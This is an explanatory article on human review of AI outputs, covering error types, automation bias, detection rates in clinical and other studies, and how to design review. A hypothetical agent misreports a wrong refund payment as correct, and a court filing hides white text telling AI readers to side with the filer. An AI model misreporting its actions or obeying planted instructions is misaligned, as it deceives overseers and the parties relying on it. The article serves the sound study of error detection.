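# Checking AI outputs: human review, quality assurance, tracing errors to their causes, and responsibility for them

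## What goes wrong in AI outputs, and what checking involves

Checking AI outputs means finding out whether the text, figures, code or actions that an AI system produces are correct, before or after someone relies on them. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Organisations use such models to draft reports, clinical notes, software and court filings. The drafts are fluent whether or not they are correct, so they mostly lack the clumsy sentences that used to help readers spot careless work. The methods for catching and tracing the errors come largely from older fields, such as auditing, factory quality control and accident investigation. Two cases that became public in 2026 illustrate the problem.

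In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a long report on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, checked the report's 45 citations. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) quotes the results. Five citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had a real source behind them but a reworded title or invented parts, and 12 were too vague or flawed for GPTZero to tell whether a source existed. About half of the claims that rested on these citations appeared to be fake or misattributed. The Register, a technology news site, also found that the report gave 55% as the share of chief executives who rank AI as a top investment priority, while KPMG's own research had 71%. KPMG took the report down and said it was reviewing the circumstances.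 In the statement Sherman quotes, KPMG did not admit that AI wrote any of the report. GPTZero inferred that it did, and has an interest in the matter, though anyone with a copy of the report could repeat its count.

The other case was more dangerous, and the public evidence for it is thinner. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September that a false intelligence report had circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo) into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again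 to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which commanders habitually treat as reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called the operation off. CNN relied on anonymous sources, four of them according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and one source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

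### Six kinds of error

The word "hallucination", which people tend to use for all such failures, is too broad to help a checker much, because these two documents went wrong in different ways and different checks would have caught them. A checker who has only the text can find contradictions, sums that do not add up, some bad inferences and the more obvious fabrications. She needs something from outside the text to find nearly all other errors, and what she needs depends on the kind of error.

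**Fabrication** is the invention of a citation, quotation, statistic or event. The invented parts of KPMG's citations are an example. Models fabricate partly because of how developers train them. A competent fabrication looks exactly like the real thing, so someone has to search for the source. The vaguest of KPMG's citations would have been easier to catch, because an editor could have questioned them without looking anything up.

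In a **misreading**, the output misreports a real source. The figure of 55% doesn't look wrong, and it would have passed a check that the cited research exists. Only someone who opened the research would discover that the correct figure is 71%. Outsiders can't tell whether the software misread the number or made it up, but this makes no difference to the checker, because a true figure exists and the report should have given it.

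**Omissions** are harder to find. Suppose a program that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes writes a note in which every sentence is true, but leaves out the patient's remark that penicillin once made her ill. A doctor who checks each line of the note against the recording will find no fault in it. To find the omission, he has to go through the recording and ask whether each thing the patient said should be in the note.

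**Outdated information** was once correct. During the Iran war, a US missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Military Times cites a CNN report in which sources briefed on preliminary findings said that US Central Command had produced the coordinates from intelligence that had not been updated to show the school. AI's role is disputed, and the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) hold people responsible instead. The example is relevant either way, because a machine that relies on an outdated file makes the same mistake as a person who does. Comparing the output with its source does not reveal the error, because the two agree. The checker needs a newer source, or at least the date of the old one.

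A **faulty inference** is a conclusion that does not follow from the materials, even if the materials are sound. The error about the ship's cargo seems to be one, as far as press accounts show. The analyst had a manifest and signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications), and the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion about the goods. If an output sets out its reasoning, a reader who knows the subject can sometimes spot the gap, but if it gives only the conclusion, she has to go back to the evidence.

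A **wrong action** may leave no trace in the text. Some systems, known as AI agents, let the model choose its own steps and operate other software. Suppose an agent that handles refunds for a shop pays the wrong customer, then writes a summary saying it paid the right one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. The distinction matters here because the summary is only a claim about the payment. To check the payment itself, someone has to look at the shop's bank records.

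### The parts of a system and the parties behind it

Any of these kinds of error can start in several places, because the model is only one part of the system. An insurer, for example, might use software to draft replies to customers who ask whether their policy covers a burst pipe.

The process begins with the customer's request, which may itself be unclear. The software puts a system prompt in front of the request. This contains standing instructions written by the system's operator, such as to keep replies short and always offer the customer an answer. An instruction to always answer can do harm, because the model may give an answer that the documents do not support. GPTZero suspected a similar problem in the KPMG case, where it thought a research tool had produced examples too readily when someone asked for cases of agentic AI in use.

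The next step, retrieval, finds documents and places them in the model's input. If it retrieves last year's policy, the reply will be out of date even if the model reads that policy correctly. The model then generates a draft from all of this material, and it can misread even the right policy. It may also use other programs, called tools, such as a calculator, a claims database or a payment system, and its mistakes can then become actions. A reviewer at the insurer reads the draft. The recipient, here the customer, then acts on it, perhaps by deciding not to call a plumber.

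A model's configuration is everything around its weights (the numbers that training sets) that shapes an output, including the system prompt, the settings, retrieval, the tools and the software that serves the model. Two firms can run the same model in different configurations and get quite different error rates.

Darapaneni and colleagues divide the system more finely, into eight layers, and offer the scheme as their own working vocabulary. Two of their additions matter for checking. Memory lets a system carry a mistake from one task into the next, and feedback turns its outputs into later source data. They use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one layer and spreads to others. The ship assessment looks like one. The first use of the chatbot produced a wrong conclusion, the second turned it into what looked like a finished intelligence report, and later readers took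 that report as their starting point.

Public accounts do not establish which parts of the system were used in that case. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the chatbot a mixture of classified intelligence and open-source information. Ynet reports that the system combined open sources with classified intelligence from government databases. If the analyst supplied all the material, an investigator would look at what he chose and how the model interpreted it. If the system fetched some of it, the investigator would also look at retrieval.

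Such a system usually involves three parties. The **developer** is the company that trained the underlying model and controls its weights. The **integrator**, often an outside contractor or a software vendor, built the working system around the model. It typically sets up retrieval and the tools and writes most of the system prompt. The **deployer**, which is the insurer in the example, is the organisation that uses the system in its own work and presents the outputs to others. It supplies the documents and decides who, if anyone, reviews the drafts. One organisation can fill two or all three of these roles, as when a bank builds its own assistant on a model bought from another company.

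Outsiders often know only who deployed an AI tool. CNN could not find out whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government system. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for military personnel, but adds that nobody has shown that the analyst used it. Even knowing which tool the analyst used might not identify the developer, since a former senior official told CNN that internal government tools need not differ fundamentally from commercial products.

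### Four basic measures

The **error rate** is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong by a standard fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone could choose the standard after the count to get the rate they wanted. For example, if each of KPMG's 45 citations must point accurately to a real source, 40 fail and the error rate is 89%. If it is enough that a determined reader could identify some real source, only the 12 untraceable citations fail and the error rate is 27%.

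A check's **detection rate**, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of errors it catches. Its **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct outputs it flags as errors. An **escaped error** is one that passes every check and reaches the person who relies on the output.

Suppose the insurer's software drafts 1,000 letters in a month with an error rate of 5%, and one clerk reviews them all with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

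| | Clerk flags | Clerk passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct letters | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

With a single check, the number of errors that escape is the number of outputs times the error rate times the share of errors the check misses, which here is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10. The clerk flags 135 letters, but 95 of them are fine, so 70% of her flags are mistaken even though her false-alarm rate is only 10%. This happens because correct letters outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so 10% of the correct letters is more than 80% of the wrong ones.

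A better model makes this imbalance worse. Suppose the error rate falls to 1% and the clerk checks as she did before. Now 10 letters are wrong, and she catches 8 and misses 2, which is better for the customers. But she also flags 99 correct letters, so only about one flag in thirteen is now right, and she may well start to doubt that checking is worthwhile.

The insurer knows only part of this table. It knows that 135 letters were flagged and, once someone has looked into them, that 40 of those were wrong. The 10 errors that escaped are among the 865 letters everyone believes to be correct, so nobody can work out the detection rate. For the same reason, the ship case, a single error caught late, is poor evidence about how well the US military catches AI errors. The Indian Express reports that a source told CNN similar hallucinations have turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community,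 but nobody has published a count of them, and the ones that went unnoticed can't be counted.

### What the human is there to do

In its statement on its withdrawn report, KPMG mentioned guidelines that require "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". The report went out despite these guidelines. Part of the problem is that "human oversight" can mean any of three jobs, each with a different chance of catching an error.

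A person may approve each output before it is sent, which many writers call having a human in the loop. At the insurer, this person is the clerk who reads every letter. In a second arrangement, often called being on the loop, letters go out by default while someone monitors the flow and intervenes when something looks wrong. The monitor can handle far more letters than the clerk but must notice a bad one in time, and some of the damage may already be done. In a third arrangement, a manager reviews aggregate results, such as a month's complaints or the error rate in a sample. The manager cannot recall a letter that a customer has already acted on, but may notice that most of the errors concern one type of policy and can have the system changed. The clerk and the monitor could not easily see that pattern from single letters.

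Approval of every output is the strictest of the three on paper, but its value depends on whether the approver really checks. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found people relying on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. In the ship case, the analyst was a human in the loop who had both the chatbot's conclusion and the evidence, and sent the report on. The officials who stopped the boarding acted more like monitors, with very little time left to intervene. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials said that the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information. One source complained that there was no real guidance on how a human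 in the loop would prevent civilian deaths when the military uses AI to select targets.

### Whether, why and who

A suspected error raises three questions: whether the output is wrong, why it is wrong, and who must answer for it. A checker needs the output, the standard and usually the source to judge whether it is wrong. An investigator needs a record of what the system did, including the documents it retrieved and the instructions it was under, to find out why. Deciding who must answer for the error requires knowing what each party promised and what the law or the profession requires of it. An organisation can act on the answer to one question before it has the others, as KPMG did when it removed its report while still looking into the circumstances.

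The argument over the Iranian school shows how easily people confuse questions of cause and responsibility. Military Times relays the explanation that the intelligence was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the failure to the military missing a note that identified the target as a school. These causes need different remedies, since updating a database doesn't help if nobody reads the note. When Albergotti's sources say that humans and not AI are to blame, "blame" covers both cause and responsibility, and evidence about one may not settle the other. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led much of the Pentagon's early work on AI, described targeting as a career field that had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, which bears on the cause. On responsibility, he told the Los Angeles Times, as The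 Decoder reports, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If he is right, the command is responsible for the strike whether the fault began with a person or a program.

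## How well people catch AI errors

The clerk's 80% detection rate in the insurance example was made up for illustration. Researchers have measured detection rates ranging from about 25% to nearly 90% among real reviewers, so a single figure for "human review" would not mean much. An organisation that wants to know how well its own reviewers do has to ask what sort of errors they face and how often.

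### Accepting wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, researchers found both kinds of error with older automation, for example in aviation.

Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on X-ray images. If it marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist orders a biopsy, she has accepted wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. If it leaves a tumour unmarked and she passes over that part of the image, she has made an error of omission. (This term refers to the reader's mistake, not to an omission in the text.) She could have disagreed with a wrong mark, but an unmarked tumour gives her no advice to question.

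In an experiment in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts selected passages in clinical text and labeled them. A program had already filled in some suggestions. The experts accepted correct suggestions more than 99% of the time. When the program had picked the right passage but the wrong label, the median user did fairly well, letting the label stand 17% of the time. But one user, whose accuracy elsewhere was above average, let 58% of the wrong labels stand.

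The suggestions did more damage in passages the program had not marked. Among the harder of these passages, which most needed a human, the median user with suggestions found 58%, and the median user without them found 74%. In exit surveys, the users with suggestions reported the opposite about how much they had added on their own initiative, so asking reviewers whether the software has made them passive may not be a good way to find out.

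A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), examined when people accept wrong advice. In it, 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each worked through ten tables and judged whether a suggested figure was correct. Experts had already determined the right answers, so the researchers could check each correction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The researchers tested the effect of effort directly by randomly assigning people to different versions of the task. They measured attitudes only through a survey beforehand, so that result may reflect other differences between people who like AI and sceptics, such as how carefully they read tables. The result on effort matters for ordinary office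 software, where approving a draft may take one click and correcting it several minutes.

Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a harsher test from a 2026 preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed). The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain and nerve conditions, with AI advice attached. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation. AI advice is seldom deliberately misleading, so the experiment is better evidence of how far physicians can follow bad advice than of how often they do.

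People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Participants first made an identification on their own, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the cases that the researchers counted, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. Researchers call this rejection algorithm aversion. For an organisation, it resembles a false alarm, because the reviewer discards good work. But these participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while someone who reviews an AI draft usually reads the draft first. The order may well matter, and some designers of review processes now have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer.

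### Fluent text and rare errors

Fluent writing makes both forms of automation bias worse. When a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, the reader has no reason to check the source. A well-organised note also looks complete, so the reader has no reason to look for what is missing.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of software that turns speech in the clinic into written records. The AI-written notes tended to score higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy. The paper also describes an older kind of error, in which a speech-recognition program changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would notice that error, but might well miss a more plausible one, such as "12 hours".

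The rates reported in the same review suggest that the software invented 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. A doctor checking the notes would therefore read about 68 sentences for every invented one. Researchers judged that 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

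People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one display in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%, largely because they gave up looking sooner. Checking a report is a different task, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages, but reviewers plausibly also stop looking sooner when errors are rare. A reviewer who has found the last 200 letters correct has good evidence that the next one is correct too, so from her point of view it is reasonable to skim it. But she can then miss an error, because a wrong letter looks like all the others at a glance.

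A better model therefore brings less benefit than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 outputs, 4% of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors. Of the 400 errors, they catch 280 and miss 120. A new model then cuts the error rate to 1%, or 100 errors. If the reviewers still catch 70%, they miss only 30. If they have grown used to correct outputs and now catch 40%, they miss 60.

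| Error rate | Wrong outputs | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 70% | 280 | 120 |
| 1% | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 2% | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |

The new model is still worth having, because even if the reviewers stopped work altogether, only 100 errors would escape, fewer than before. But an organisation that expected 30 escaped errors and got 60 would have underestimated its risk by half. In the last row, the new model makes half as many errors as the old one, but just as many reach the people who rely on the outputs, because the reviewers catch a smaller share.

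Reviewers also find errors less often. At first they find one in about every 36 outputs they read. With a 1% error rate and a 40% detection rate, they find one in every 250, and a manager might reasonably ask whether reviewing is a good use of their time. The fall in the detection rate from 70% to 40% is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one. In the visual search experiment, the detection rate fell from 93% to 70% when targets became fifty times rarer, whereas here errors have become only four times rarer.

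### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Medicine has the best evidence on people who check AI-written text as part of their job. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes the design. Each doctor received 18 messages of the kind patients send through a clinic's website, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

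On average the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix each error adequately, so no draft was much harder than the others. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. With 20 doctors and four errors, the estimate is rough, but it would have to be far off for these doctors to be a dependable check.

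*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, reports a trial in a paediatric emergency department. The trial came closer to ordinary work because the patients were real. When a child goes home from an emergency department, a doctor prepares papers that record what happened and tell the family what to do next. The researchers randomised 153 children. For some, doctors assembled the papers from standard templates, as usual. For the others, a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them, and a doctor reviewed and signed the draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional papers and 58 with AI-assisted ones.

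The main outcome was whether families' understanding at follow-up agreed with the medical record. Agreement was almost the same in both groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The trial therefore provides no evidence that the AI drafts changed families' understanding, although a modest effect either way remains possible.

The doctors clearly reviewed the drafts, since they edited 48 of the 58, but how well they corrected errors depended on the type. The model had made 22 additions that nothing in the child's record supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). The model had also expanded 22 medical abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only 6 (27%).

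An unsupported addition is a fabrication, and the doctor has a fair chance of noticing it because she knows the child and remembers no such thing. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is closer to a misreading. In a doctor's notes, "PE" can mean a physical examination or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. That mix-up would probably alarm anyone who read it, but many abbreviations have two ordinary meanings. The wrong one then produces a normal-looking sentence about something that really is in the record. The doctor has to check the original shorthand to catch the error, and she has little reason to do so when the sentence reads well.

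These numbers are small, so chance could have affected them considerably. If the errors were independent of one another, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for additions and from about 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference in detection rates is probably real, though its size is uncertain. However, independence is doubtful, because a doctor in a hurry may miss two errors in the same document.

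The uncaught errors seem to have done little harm. Raters found no discrepancy they considered seriously consequential in the 117 final records intended for doctors. That result is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one in forty records, or about one in twenty for the 58 AI-assisted records alone. The trial took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's long-term health.

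Yesil draws a lesson that applies beyond hospitals. Edits are easy to count, but the count can be high even when reviewers miss most errors of a particular type. A manager who knew only that doctors had edited 48 of 58 drafts would probably conclude that review was working.

### Experience, and the comparison with AI alone

Experience seems to protect radiologists only partly from wrong AI suggestions. The best-known test of this in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays for signs of cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions and made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about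 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), covers studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. It includes evidence that readers' accuracy also falls when an AI misses a cancer, and a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians even though they had received training in AI. Sánchez nevertheless classes the evidence of harm as a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits, such as simulated reading sessions.

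The randomised trials of AI in actual screening suggest the opposite. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women in its full analysis, compared standard reading by two radiologists with AI-supported reading. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, while their workload fell by 44%. They caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, with no increase in false alarms. Cancer in a screening programme is about as rare as the targets in the hardest version of the visual search experiment, so rarity alone does not prevent people from doing well with AI support.

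MASAI is consistent with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, who looked at what happens when the AI is wrong. MASAI measured the result over all cases, most of which the AI presumably got right. A radiologist may gain more from the cancers an AI points out than she loses from its mistakes. But the reviewer is there to catch those mistakes, so the cases in which the AI is wrong are the ones that matter for judging a review process.

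*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. These losses came mainly in decision tasks, while people with AI tended to do better than either alone when creating something. They also tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

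Such a loss appeared in a trial that Sánchez cites. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently made too little use of good advice, as the cadets had. A reviewer who overrules a more accurate model can make the results worse, and this will happen more often as models improve unless reviewers learn where the model is weak. We can't tell from these scores how many of the model's errors the physicians caught, because an average score combines the errors they corrected with the correct answers they changed to wrong ones.

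### Reviews that removed most errors

There is also good evidence for human review. In a study of speech-recognition notes that O´Kane and colleagues describe, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than Biro's doctors achieved. One likely reason is that errors were common, so the reviewers had every reason to stay alert. Another is that a program that mishears speech often writes something odd, which a language model seldom does. The study shows that people can remove most errors when the errors are frequent and easy to recognise, which is less and less true of errors from current models.

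In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) tested the value of review by asking 17 eye doctors in Kyoto to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. Some doctors edited AI drafts, while others wrote from scratch, and the researchers kept the unedited drafts for comparison. Specialists then rated the documents without knowing how each was written. They generally rated the edited drafts highest, and they rated the unedited drafts lowest. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI work well together when they create something.

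The Kyoto result has limits. The draft-writing software ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already old when the paper came out, and a weak model leaves more for doctors to improve. The department had also co-developed the software with the company behind it. The raters scored overall quality, so a doctor could have raised the score by improving style and conciseness while leaving an error in place.

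Editing can also remove correct material. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a similar comparison in South Korea, with six emergency doctors and 50 test cases. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, gives the scores on a scale from 1 to 5. AI drafts edited by doctors scored higher than handwritten notes for correctness (4.38 to 4.20) and completeness (4.23 to 4.03). But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, slightly higher than the edited ones. The difference is small, but it suggests that the doctors' edits removed some material that the raters thought belonged in the notes.

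### Planted errors and daily work

Much of the evidence on missed errors comes from simulations in which researchers plant the errors themselves. Because the researchers know where every error is, they can count the ones that reviewers miss, which the insurer could not do with its letters. They can also give every reviewer the same errors, so that no reviewer does better just by getting easier ones.

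Simulations lack the ordinary work setting, which could bias their results in either direction. Participants have no patient to harm and no reputation to lose, so they may check less carefully than they would at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. Five of the studies that found automation bias had used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, on questions where they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Among studies in which experts did something close to their real work, three found much weaker bias and four found none. The survey suggests that many earlier participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

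This is a serious objection to much of the older literature, but it does not refute the medical findings. Biro's participants were doctors doing a familiar task, though the patients were fictitious. In the paediatric trial, the patients were real and the doctors had to sign the papers, yet they let through 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations.

In other respects, a simulation makes reviewers look better than they would at work. More than a fifth of the drafts in Biro's study contained an error, and doctors who meet errors less often may well catch a smaller share of them. Doctors at work also have less time to check each draft because patients are waiting. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 30 patients a day would spend more than two hours editing notes.

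Real use also has protections that a simulation leaves out. The simplest is that clinicians don't use many of the drafts, so errors in those drafts never reach patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts for patient messages. The software also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, so the low figure only partly reflects how good the professionals thought the drafts were. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real pilots, and found that clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Pharmacists or puzzled patients will ask about some of the errors that do get sent.

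Observing daily work has its own weakness because reviewers can report only what they notice. At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors tried out AI-written summaries of patients' stays for ten weeks. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that they gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, flagging omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. These figures are useful evidence about the software and confirm that doctors can spot omissions when asked to look. But they don't show what share of the errors the doctors caught, because they exclude any errors the doctors missed.

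The paediatric trial partly avoided both problems, because the model made its own mistakes and the doctors were treating real children. But this design requires people to compare the unedited drafts and the final papers with the medical record, which is slow work even for 58 children. If the people making the comparison missed a wrong expansion that the doctor had also missed, it is not among the 22, and the true detection rate is lower than 27%.

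## Designing a review that people can carry out

A clerk who has two minutes per letter and no copy of the customer's policy can't review AI output properly, however careful she is. Hopkins, who has worked in policing and investigations in Britain, thinks the usual response to a missed error, telling people to check more carefully, overlooks the real failure. When a risk assessment lists only "human review" as a safeguard, he asks in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* what the reviewer could see, what she had to verify, and what happened to the document after she approved it.

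### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs the source material first, because most errors can't be seen in the text alone. Hopkins describes a case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody found the problem by reading the AI-generated transcripts more closely.

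A reviewer may also need to see the input the system received. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, another of Hopkins's cases, a man without a lawyer hid white text on a white background in his court filings, most of it telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. But a clerk who checked an AI summary of such a filing against the visible page would not know why the summary was so favourable. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *VITAL*, a scheme for testing AI agents in drug development. A reviewer at the end of a long process can reject an implausible recommendation, but she can't tell that the system failed to retrieve a document unless her screen shows what it did retrieve. Moving her approval to an earlier step doesn't solve this, because she then has little control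 over what the system does afterwards.

Next she needs a stated standard, such as a checklist. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Fagan introduced formal inspections of computer programs in 1976. His inspectors worked from written checklists, recorded every defect, and approved nothing until someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%, though the benefits varied from place to place. A checklist for an insurer's letters would have to name the facts that every letter must contain, such as the deadline for a claim.

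The standard should also tell the reviewer which mistake is worse. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts a bank that wrongly blocks a payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that misses a breast cancer. The paper is by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It covers automated decisions of all kinds, but most of its recommendations apply equally to drafts.

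How much time reviewers have for each case depends on their targets as much as on staffing. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

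Competence means knowing the subject and how the system tends to fail. The EDPS recommends that training include real cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Training alone is probably not enough, since the physicians described in the previous section had received AI training and were still misled by wrong advice.

A reviewer who finds an error must also have the authority to reject the output. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were officially allowed to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Even without such orders, people seem to do what they guess their employer wants. The European Data Protection Supervisor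 (EDPS) describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Finally, someone has to make sure that the version the reviewer approved is the one that goes out. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a case in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer filed a petition full of false citations, including one to a case that does not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, he said that he normally has AI software do the research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said that he had done so this time too and had removed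 all the false citations, but had then made his final edits in the wrong file and submitted the AI's original draft. The court did not decide whether this was true, but held that the mistake would not excuse him even if it was. On 12 August 2026, it referred him to the Florida Bar, which disciplines lawyers.

If his account is accurate, he caught the fabrications, but the court received them anyway. He promised to confirm that he has the right draft before he files it, but that depends on the same busy person paying attention. Hopkins instead wants approval tied to a specific version, so that nobody can change a document unnoticed after the check. Software can do this by calculating a short code from the contents of the approved file. Changing even a comma changes the code, and the system then blocks the file from being sent until someone approves it again.

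The lawyer also gave the court the corrected petition that he said he had meant to file. It did not mention that the court had no power to hear this kind of petition, a point settled since at least 1979. Version control would not have prevented this omission, and neither would checking the draft's citations, because that can't reveal a missing case.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has all of this may still accept a wrong draft because she reads it before thinking about the matter herself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think first. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

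Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs called cognitive forcing functions, which are obstacles that push people to think before they accept an answer. In the first design, participants made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

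| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
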